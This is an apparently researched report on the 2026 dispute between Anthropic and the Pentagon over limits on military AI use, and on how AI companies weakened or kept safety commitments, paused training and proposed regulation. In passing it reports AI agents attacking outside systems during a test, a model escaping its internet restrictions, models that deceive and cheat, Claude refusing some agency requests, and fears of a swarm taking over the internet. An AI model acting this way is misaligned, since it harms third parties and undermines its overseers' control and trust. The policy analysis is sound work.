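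A change of party doesn't fully explain the reversal either. Trump's first administration adopted the ethics principles, and Biden's kept and extended them. Trump's second administration had different leaders, and by then companies were releasing much more capable models at short intervals. The change in leadership probably explains most of what happened in 2025 and 2026, but it doesn't explain why the council stopped meeting in 2024, when the officials who had promised that responsible AI would bring speed were still in charge. That looks more like ordinary neglect of work that had no deadline and too few staff.

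Britain used similar language but took a different course. In June 2022, the month in which Hicks signed her strategy, the Ministry of Defence published *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, with five principles of its own. It presented them as a way to enable AI adoption rather than constrain it. In November 2024, four months after Labour replaced the Conservatives in government, the ministry issued JSP 936, a directive that turned the principles into detailed requirements for defence organisations. These included making senior officers responsible for the ethical use of AI.

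Britain was also under growing pressure to move faster, and the government's Strategic Defence Review of June 2025 called for the armed forces to buy some commercial technology within three months. The British case therefore shows that an instrumental justification can survive both a new government and a demand for faster purchases. But the test was mild, because Labour had not come to power promising to scrap its predecessor's approach to military AI, and Britain was not trying to preserve a lead over China. JSP 936 is also internal policy, so a British minister who shared Hegseth's views could rewrite it without asking Parliament.

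## Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

After Hegseth ordered officials to put the all-lawful-uses standard into every AI contract, suppliers had to choose between the department's business and their own limits on how it used their models. Anthropic kept its limits, although the department was already a customer and might have become its largest.

American defense and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. In July 2025 the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for military users were looser than its terms for the public. They allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but had always excluded mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which software picks a target and fires without a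 human decision.

That autumn the department wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its generative AI platform, and told Anthropic to remove every restriction. Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those two. From December, Dario Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, exchanged emails and draft contract terms.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company three days to accept the standard. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

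The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Agencies such as the Defense Department had up to six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced the supply-chain label. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the armed forces. He signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael sent Amodei another draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

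### What each side feared

Amodei gave different reasons for the two exclusions. He argued that Claude could not yet operate autonomous weapons reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. This objection should weaken as models improve. On surveillance, he argued that AI enables monitoring that existing law was not written to address, and a better model would make that problem worse. Besides these practical reasons, Anthropic gave a non-instrumental one, telling the court that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values".

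The department mainly objected to a software company deciding how the country fights, because elected leaders and the officers under them answer to the public for those decisions and the company does not. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would hardly have time for that call. Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* quotes Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, as saying that the military needed full access to any model built into its sensitive systems.

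In a memo of 2 March, Michael also warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic presented evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot reach, alter or shut down a model after delivery. It also cannot see the military's prompts. The department and its cloud suppliers test each new version before anyone uses it in operations.

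The government then argued more narrowly that Anthropic could secretly build its moral and policy judgments into a new version before delivering it. Tests cannot easily rule this out, because nobody can try every situation in advance. Anthropic openly trains Claude to follow a written set of principles, but every supplier shapes its models through training. The government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, but said it could not trust Anthropic.

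The dispute complicates the argument that safety builds trust. The department did not doubt Claude's quality, and until the dispute government customers had given Anthropic only positive feedback on its performance. The exclusions protected people outside the contract, such as Americans whom the military might monitor, and the department saw those exclusions as a reason to trust Anthropic less.

### Two laws and two courts

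Hegseth applied the label under two separate laws. Anthropic had to challenge them in different courts, which reached opposite conclusions.

| | Case in California | Case in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the label | Section 3252 of Title 10, a purchasing power of the defense secretary | Section 4713 of Title 41, part of a 2018 law for federal agencies |
| Whose interference counts | "an adversary" | "any person" |
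| What they might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | Sabotage, malicious functions, data extraction or other manipulation |
| Other measures at issue | Trump's ban across the government and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings | None |
| Early ruling | Blocked all the measures, 26 March | Refused to suspend the label, 8 April |
| Judgment | Mainly for Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 25 September |

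In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She pointed out that Anthropic had kept the same two exclusions for two years, during which the department gave it a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting. Officials did not mention a supply-chain risk in the government's records until the disagreement became public. Michael then complained in his memo of Anthropic's "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

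Lin also thought officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security a few days before he declared it a danger. In April, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use it. Lin stressed that the department was free to choose another supplier, but she objected to the breadth of the punishment and the lack of a hearing beforehand.

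The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court in Washington, upheld the other label by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas held that the department had "ample support" for treating Claude as a risk. Anthropic admitted that it builds restrictions into the model, and these had more than once stopped government users from completing a task. A dispute had also arisen over whether the contract allowed the military to use Claude in an operation then under way abroad. Katsas concluded that this had left the department uncertain whether Claude would perform as needed.

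Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted Katsas as describing the "deeply sobering prospect" of models that shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. This concern applies even if Anthropic is not an enemy, because a supplier acting on its conscience could cause the same failure as a saboteur and put the soldiers who depend on the software in equal danger.

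Judge Lin treated the two incidents as misunderstandings that the parties had settled, while Judge Katsas treated them as evidence that similar problems might happen again, perhaps at a worse moment. In one, in 2025, Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Lin noted that Anthropic promptly helped to fix the problem. In the other, an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about Claude's role in the overseas operation. Lin found no evidence that the company had tried to stop the use, and Amodei told the department before the ban that he had no objection.

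The wording of the laws may explain part of the split, since "any person" covers an American company more easily than "an adversary" does, but it cannot explain why the judges disagreed about retaliation. Katsas reasoned, in a passage reproduced in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026), that Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding without suffering for it. The department kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January calling for limits on AI weapons, and acted only when he refused the contract term.

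Both judges asked what had changed just before the ban. Lin thought it was the publicity and Katsas thought it was the refusal, but the timing fits either answer because Amodei had made his final refusal in a public statement. The burden of proof therefore mattered. Lin required the government to show that it would have imposed the same measures if Anthropic had refused in private, and found that it had not shown this. Katsas required Anthropic to prove that its speech had caused the exclusion.

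Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented in Washington because she thought the 2018 law did not authorize the label. She did not decide the free speech question. At the hearing in May, she had said she could see no evidence of malice, according to Law & Crime.

The rulings leave Anthropic partly excluded. Lin struck down Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's attempt to stop contractors from doing any business with the company. But the label Katsas upheld still bars Claude from the department's systems and from contractors' work for the department.

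### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of hostility. CCIA, a technology trade association, made a similar complaint in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). The worry is understandable because almost every software company restricts how customers may use its products.

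Leon Panetta, a former CIA director and defense secretary, was among the request's supporters. According to Law360's *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, the supporters argued that Anthropic's position strengthens the government's global lead in AI and conforms with Catholic teaching. The two arguments are independent, so a judge could accept the moral one while doubting that the limits help America compete.

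Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, which supports the administration, defended the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He accepted that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he thought Lin's judgment gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates by keeping control over lawful military uses.

The full court had not announced a decision by late November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought the court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

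### What the competitors accepted

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The published terms allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, and barred the models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. After public criticism, OpenAI and the department added a promise that the military would not intentionally use the models for domestic surveillance of Americans.

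OpenAI's limit on weapons depends on rules that the government can change. If the revision of Directive 3000.09 that Trump ordered in June requires less human control, OpenAI's limit will weaken, whereas Anthropic's exclusion would have stayed the same. In a staff memo that soon leaked, Amodei called the safeguards in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He was criticizing a rival that had just taken his customer, but the two companies' terms do differ.

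Elon Musk's xAI had accepted the all-lawful-uses standard for classified work shortly before the ban. Google reportedly agreed in April that the department could use its models for any lawful government purpose. Under the reported terms, Google's AI was not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google had no veto over lawful operations.

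In June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher* that 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic by 10 September.

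Anthropic's refusal therefore did little to stop the military from using AI in the ways Anthropic had excluded. Its indirect effect may have been larger. OpenAI tightened its surveillance terms after customers and employees compared them with Anthropic's, which is roughly what one would expect from a race to the top. But competitors copied only the terms that the department was willing to accept. None of them is known to have gained a right to refuse a lawful use, the issue over which Anthropic lost the contract.

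### Gains and losses

The dispute gave Anthropic a burst of popularity. The day after the ban, Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's US App Store. The app analytics company Sensor Tower estimated that US uninstalls of ChatGPT rose by 295 percent in a day. Some users organized a boycott of OpenAI. Anthropic said in the same period that its paid subscriptions had more than doubled since the start of the year, though much of that growth came before the ban.

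Some of the new users may have tried Claude only because they learned from the news that it existed. The uninstalls are better evidence that people cared about the dispute, because ChatGPT users who disliked the app could delete it without having heard of Claude. But uninstalling an app does not necessarily end a subscription, and a surge over one weekend is weak evidence of how long the new users stayed.

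The $200 million agreement was small for Anthropic. Spread evenly over two years, it would bring in at most $25 million a quarter, about half a percent of the company's $4.7 billion revenue in the first quarter of 2026. About 417,000 extra subscribers paying $20 a month would bring in the same amount.

The label threatened much larger losses. Anthropic told the court in California that if all the measures stood, it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defense contractors and other clients connected with the department. It forecast a total loss of "multiple billions of dollars" for 2026, though Reuters described this as business already lost. Replacing $3 billion a year, for example, would take 12.5 million new subscribers at $20 a month. Judge Lin's injunction removed most of the pressure within a month.

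One partner with a multimillion-dollar annual contract had already replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers had contacted Anthropic, worried about being associated with it. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors consider whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*. A contractor may decide that removing Claude everywhere is simpler than proving it never used the model on military work, so Anthropic can lose sales that the label does not legally forbid.

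Anthropic also had to pay for two lawsuits at once. Even tens of millions of dollars in legal fees would be small compared with the forecast losses, but they do not include the time that Amodei and his colleagues spent on the dispute.

The effect on recruitment is less clear. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic, and Caitlin Kalinowski, a senior OpenAI hardware executive, resigned over her company's deal. They evidently cared about the limits, but supporting a competitor in court is much easier than going to work for it, and Kalinowski did not leave for Anthropic.

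Anthropic's revenue rose by 144 percent in the quarter after the ban. The dispute did not cripple the company, but nobody knows how fast it would have grown otherwise. Its shortage of computing power probably reduced the losses, because other customers could use any capacity that departing contractors freed.

### Principle or calculation

Anthropic's conduct before the ban is good evidence that it acted on principle. It had excluded the two uses since it began working with the department, long before the exclusions brought it any publicity. No law or contract required it to keep them. In private emails, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which would have lost Anthropic the work and earned it little attention. When he refused to drop the exclusions on 26 February, he had known for two days that Hegseth was threatening Anthropic with far more than the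 loss of the contract.

Other facts fit the view that Anthropic was protecting its reputation. It had given up most of its restrictions and kept two that were easy to defend in public. The surveillance exclusion protected Americans, who include many of the company's customers and staff, but Anthropic allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence. Amodei discussed the subject with the New York Times during the talks. Michael accused Anthropic of using the negotiations for public relations, although Hegseth and other officials were also making their case publicly. In the same week, Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, so it was willing to make some compromises on safety.

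Refusing could even have made commercial sense, depending on what Amodei expected the courts to do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he thought the label had a 20 percent chance of standing and would cost $3 billion if it did. Adding the contract's $100 million a year brings the expected loss to $700 million, a little under 4 percent of annual revenue at the first quarter's rate. A manager might hope to recover that much from customers who admired the refusal, or fear losing as much through resignations if the company gave in. If Amodei was certain that the label would stand, the expected loss would be $3.1 billion, or about 16 percent, and the commercial case would be much weaker.

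Amodei has not published such a forecast and may not have made one. Even if he did, he could have refused on principle while also expecting to be admired for it. An executive who cared only about profit would still have had reason to seek a compromise before the deadline, because the threatened loss was large and the gain in reputation was uncertain. The refusal is therefore some evidence of principle, but weaker evidence than the size of the threat suggests.

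Anthropic's persistence is harder to interpret. In October, long after the surge in downloads, it was still fighting the label, even though giving in might have seemed cheaper. But accepting the all-lawful-uses standard by then might not have won back the department's business, because the department had told the California court that it feared Anthropic might secretly alter Claude whatever the contract said.

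## What AI companies did when caution cost time

In 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. On 24 February 2026, it replaced this with weaker promises that depend largely on what its rivals do. That same week, it refused to give up its limits on military use of its models.

AI companies have responded in four main ways when a safety rule became costly or looked likely to.

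| Response | Examples |
|---|---|
| Dropping the rule | Google, February 2025 |
| Making the rule depend on rivals | OpenAI, April 2025; Anthropic, February 2026 |
| Keeping to caution at a limited cost | OpenAI, August and September 2026; Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Asking for a rule that binds everyone | Anthropic and OpenAI, autumn 2026 |

### Dropped pledges and hurried tests

Google adopted AI principles in 2018, after thousands of its employees protested against its work on the Pentagon's Project Maven. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Later that year, Google withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit the principles.

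In February 2025 Google removed the list of AI applications it had pledged not to pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, wrote in a blog post that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead it. They promised to keep following international law and to weigh benefits against risks. Fourteen months later Google reportedly accepted the Pentagon's demand to use its AI for any lawful purpose. Google had kept the pledge for nearly seven years, so it had some force, but only staff and public opinion held the company to it.

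A company can also keep a safety rule but put less work into following it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving testers only days to check its latest models for dangerous abilities, compared with six months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester recalled that some of that model's dangerous abilities were found only two months into testing. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Automation may speed up tests that have already been designed, but it helps less with finding abilities that nobody has thought to look for.

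Some safety reports have come out after the models they cover, too. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a safety report about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 that July and published its report in August. The companies may have finished their tests before release, but outsiders could not object to the results until people were already using the models.

Companies have sometimes chosen to wait. In July 2025 OpenAI postponed a model that anyone could download, saying the model needed more safety tests, and released it a few weeks later. A company cannot recall such a model once people have copies. Anthropic went further in April 2026 by withholding Mythos Preview from the public.

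### Waiting only if rivals wait

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. The clause allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised that it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly and check that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. It also promised to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI is not known to have used the clause.

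Anthropic's 2023 policy looked much stricter. It sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. If a model became able to help make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic had to have the stricter ASL-3 safeguards ready or pause training. But the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen the rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state developing AI recklessly enough to risk catastrophe. A footnote in the 2024 version said that Anthropic might lower its requirements if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards.

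Anthropic also made small changes to its rules when they became inconvenient. In 2024 it finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, according to the notes on past versions in Anthropic (2026). On 14 May 2025, eight days before it released its first model under ASL-3, it narrowed that level's security standard so that it no longer had to protect its models against sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal one. Anthropic argued, perhaps rightly, that few employees could steal a model and that misuse by large numbers of users was the greater danger.

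The policy still had an effect. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) wrote that having to meet ASL-3 had pushed it to develop better filters against weapons misuse. It said it had met that standard alone and at a reasonable cost, but doubted it could do the same at higher levels. It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but it thought this would go against the spirit of the policy.

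Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) gave a further reason for rewriting the promise. If one developer paused while others went ahead with poor safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research, and the world might become more dangerous. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not happened yet but considered it likely enough to prepare for, so it rewrote the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

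Anthropic now separates what it plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. It still promises at least its ASL-3 protections against people with basic scientific training who want to make known types of biological or chemical weapons. For AI that could automate AI research, it recommends that every developer have security strong enough to resist top-tier states. Its own plan is to pursue ambitious security research, keep logs of all critical development work and publish risk reports that outsiders review. In terms of the earlier model, Anthropic kept a floor it had already reached and made most protections above it depend on others.

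An appendix on competitors sets out when Anthropic will wait.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | To delay until its own safeguards are at least as good as theirs |
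| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

Anthropic does not promise to delay in a close race against a competitor with weak safeguards. The pressure to cut corners is greatest in such a race, which is probably also the most common situation. Amodei wrote in his November essay that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, on the forum LessWrong).

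The promises resemble the strategy that sustains pacing in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where each firm holds back as long as the other does. But Anthropic has to wait only if it has strong evidence about its competitors, who keep much of their work secret. If two companies adopted the same appendix and each lacked evidence about the other, neither would have to slow down.

The first two promises also apply only to "highly capable" models, and Anthropic's definition of that term changed. In February it meant a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. By July, in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), it meant that AI could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI had probably helped to double the rate of progress. For example, if computing power and better algorithms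 together normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 each year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9) in one year.

Under the July version, the threshold is also not crossed if AI tools greatly speed up research while other factors slow it down enough to keep overall progress constant. Some people might have counted this case, but Anthropic reasons that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. That reading is defensible, though Anthropic itself sets the threshold at which it would have to wait.

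Some later changes made the policy stricter. Since April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust has been able to request an outside review of a risk report, and Anthropic needs the Trust's approval for its choice of reviewers. Anthropic also added a statement that it would "strongly consider" pausing in situations the appendix does not cover, though it described this as a clarification. In July, however, it reduced internal scrutiny to protect highly sensitive information as the company grew. The policy now requires that at least 200 employees see the unredacted reports, instead of all staff with regular clearance.

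### Would stopping alone help?

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the new policy in an interview with TIME. He said Anthropic would help no one by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who helped revise the policy, defended it at greater length on LessWrong. He thought a rigid promise to pause could do more harm than good when others would carry on, and that difficult but achievable goals were a better way to improve safeguards.

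Both men were concerned with the total risk to the world, and neither argued that safety had stopped being good for business. Someone who cared only about that risk could agree with them. An institution that values safety for its own sake may therefore weaken a safety rule if it believes the rule would make the world less safe.

Whether the belief is correct depends on how competitors would respond to a pause. RogerDearnaley gave a hypothetical example in a comment on StanislavKrym's post. If the transition to very powerful AI has an 80 percent chance of going well when Anthropic develops it quickly, but only a 60 percent chance when somebody else does, then Anthropic would make a good outcome less likely by stopping alone.

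The calculation changes if a pause might persuade others to slow down. Let q be the probability that they do, and suppose that a slow transition has a 95 percent chance of going well, a figure invented for this example. The chance of a good outcome after a pause is then

0.95q + 0.6(1 − q) = 0.6 + 0.35q

This is higher than 0.8 if q is above 57 percent. If competitors are less likely than that to follow, Anthropic should keep going. The example leaves out partial pauses, and nobody knows these numbers. Every company can also make the same argument, since most executives presumably consider their own company more careful than its rivals. If they all make it, none will pause, even if all would prefer a slower race.

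Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's example also encourages others to race towards superintelligence. The company spreads its safety practices by being at the frontier, but he considers even its best practices "woefully inadequate", so he doubts that the world benefits overall. He considers Anthropic's record mixed. Sometimes it does the right thing even when that puts it at a disadvantage, and sometimes it does not. At other times circumstances leave it no choice, and outsiders may not be able to tell.

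### Pauses after the incidents

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems, including those of the AI platform Hugging Face, during a test of the company's models. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, a training stage in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. It kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*.

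The two reasons OpenAI gave in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* were the attack and early evidence that its coming model Astra might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's own rule therefore seems to have contributed to a decision that slowed its work.

OpenAI's two-week pause in training frontier models came at an awkward time, according to *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. OpenAI's revenue had grown by 18 percent in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, but its operating loss had risen from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion, and some investors were disappointed that it was falling behind Anthropic. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring would need about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitored. That is twice the overhead that Jan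 Leike thought might be prohibitive, although his figure was for a finished product.

Chief executive Sam Altman still expected to release a new model soon and said the pause would affect later models. Some readers suspected the pause was marketing or an excuse for a training run that had gone badly, but outsiders had no way to check.

Amodei wrote in September that every frontier company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it. He feared that a more capable swarm of agents, as misaligned as the one in the incident, could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He argued that a pause would have made little sense in 2023 because researchers could have learned little about the dangers of later models from the weak ones of the time. By 2026, models could deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could use extra time well. He thought an extra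 year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan had three steps. First, AI companies would admit embedded evaluators, independent experts with nearly the same access as employees, to check whether the companies kept their promises. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step because it could not carry out the others alone.

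Altman told staff that OpenAI was open to slowing down alongside other leading laboratories, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Slashdot's *Altman Considers Slowing Down AI Development* (2026). He then promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators, according to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The race to the top would predict this, although the recent incidents gave OpenAI reasons of its own. Altman said the shift towards safety would have a cost but would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026). His justification was at least partly instrumental, since it appealed to public confidence.

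After another model got round its internet restrictions on 20 September, OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models and stopped running them with tools. It also decided to start a new training run instead of resuming the one for the model involved, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*. Starting again wastes much of the computing power already used, so OpenAI gave up more than it would have with a short wait.

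In November Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said the company wanted to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from teams that advance the frontier to work such as alignment, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

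Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026).

Anthropic's delay is better evidence than OpenAI's pauses of a willingness to make sacrifices for safety. OpenAI stopped after embarrassing failures and during a Senate investigation, when continuing might have hurt it more than stopping. Anthropic was under less immediate pressure, although its own models had also broken into outside systems that summer. Amodei presented the delay as a decision to hold the next generation of models to a higher standard. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy would have required the delay only in the situations listed in its appendix, and he did not claim that any of them applied.

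The delay may still have set Anthropic back less than it seems. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the company might have just finished pretraining other models and would use its chips for the next stage of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside the company would probably expose such a trick. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they are allowed to publish what they find.

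### What six weeks buys

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. But the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thought its model slightly underestimated the effect (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

The two figures differ so much because Anthropic delayed one training run, not its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the run can use those improvements when it starts, which recovers most of the lost time.

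Waiting before using each new model for research has a larger effect. AI increasingly helps build its successors, so each delay also holds back later generations. The project estimated how far different waits would postpone two milestones.

| Wait before each new model may help with AI research | Delay until AI fully automates AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
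| 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, as Amodei proposes for a law | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. The estimate for the longer wait is based on the generous assumption that a law would take effect in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. Anthropic has adopted the 14-day wait only as an experiment and may end it.

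The forecast's median of 2 to 3 days is less than 1 percent of the extra year that Amodei hoped would greatly reduce the risk. However, postponing dangerous capabilities was not his main reason for delaying the run. If the delay lets Anthropic prevent the theft of a powerful model, it could be worth far more than the forecast suggests. The forecast also leaves out any effect of Anthropic's example on other companies, which was part of Amodei's purpose.

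The figures show that a delay can be expensive for a company without making the world much safer, because Anthropic's competitors and its own researchers continue to advance the technology while the training run is on hold. Lifland and his colleagues want a much longer slowdown because they expect that making superintelligence safe will take many years. They recommend pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, then trying to negotiate an international agreement.

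### Asking for a rule that binds everyone

In the same November essay, Amodei outlined a law for all frontier developers. They would have to assess risks, undergo outside tests and accept embedded evaluators. They would also have to wait before using much more powerful models to build the next generation. The government could block the training or release of a model that endangered the public. States could pass stricter laws, and a company that complied would still be liable for harm caused by its carelessness.

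Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours later. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they proposed limiting how far superintelligence could exceed human abilities and raising the limit as safety measures improved. Their reason, that people should keep control of their own future, does not depend on winning. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, described the proposal as a call for laboratories to agree on such limits.

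They also argued that common standards would keep more careful companies from falling behind, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后OpenAI也呼吁放缓AI发展* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch's reporting. OpenAI added that its September pause had put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Both statements imply that caution can set a company back, at least when its competitors do not share it.

OpenAI did not explain who would enforce the limits. It suggested basing them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, conceded that laboratories cannot easily compare their perplexity scores and that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within a perplexity limit while its model became much more capable.

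Lifland and his colleagues doubt that a regulator can reliably judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. They would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research, the kind of limit that Gan studied in the model of three laboratories. Officials would still have to measure how much computing power a company uses and for what, but they would not have to predict what a new model might do.

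Companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, because an agreement to limit output can amount to a cartel. Amodei has asked for an antitrust waiver in the United States, as Constantin reported in September. TechSpot reported that Altman's support for slowing down had helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* predicted that OpenAI would soon find out how hard it is to get all frontier developers to agree. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that laboratories that cannot control their systems should shut down.

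A company that asks for a law gives up little until the law passes, so asking is weak evidence of principle. An insincere company could ask for strict rules while expecting Congress to reject them. Anthropic's request is more credible because it has adopted part of its own proposal, but it chose a 14-day wait for itself rather than the 60 to 90 days it proposed for everyone.

### What could make a company wait

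Both companies have bodies or rules that are supposed to stop them from putting speed first. None is known to have stopped a model against management's wishes.

| What binds the company | What it allows or requires | Known effect |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's safety framework | Requires certain safeguards, but the board can change it | Led to filters, but no known pause |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | Can appoint four of seven directors and ask for outside reviews of risk reports | No known delay |
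| Public benefit charters of both companies | Let directors put other people's interests before profit | No known delay |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Requires stronger safeguards for more dangerous models | Contributed to the August pause |
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can stop a release | No known use of this power |
| Embedded evaluators | Can inspect work and report problems | Too new to judge |

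The trust could matter most if Anthropic wanted to justify going ahead with a dangerous model by pointing to its competitors. If that argument plays a major part in the decision, both the board and the trust must approve the risk report. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust before changing the policy, so the board could remove this requirement without the trust's consent. The trust would then have to rely on the directors it had appointed.

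The charters allow directors to be careful but barely require it. Under Delaware law, only stockholders can sue directors for failing to balance profit against other interests, so a cyberattack victim who owns no shares cannot sue on this ground. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough to sue.

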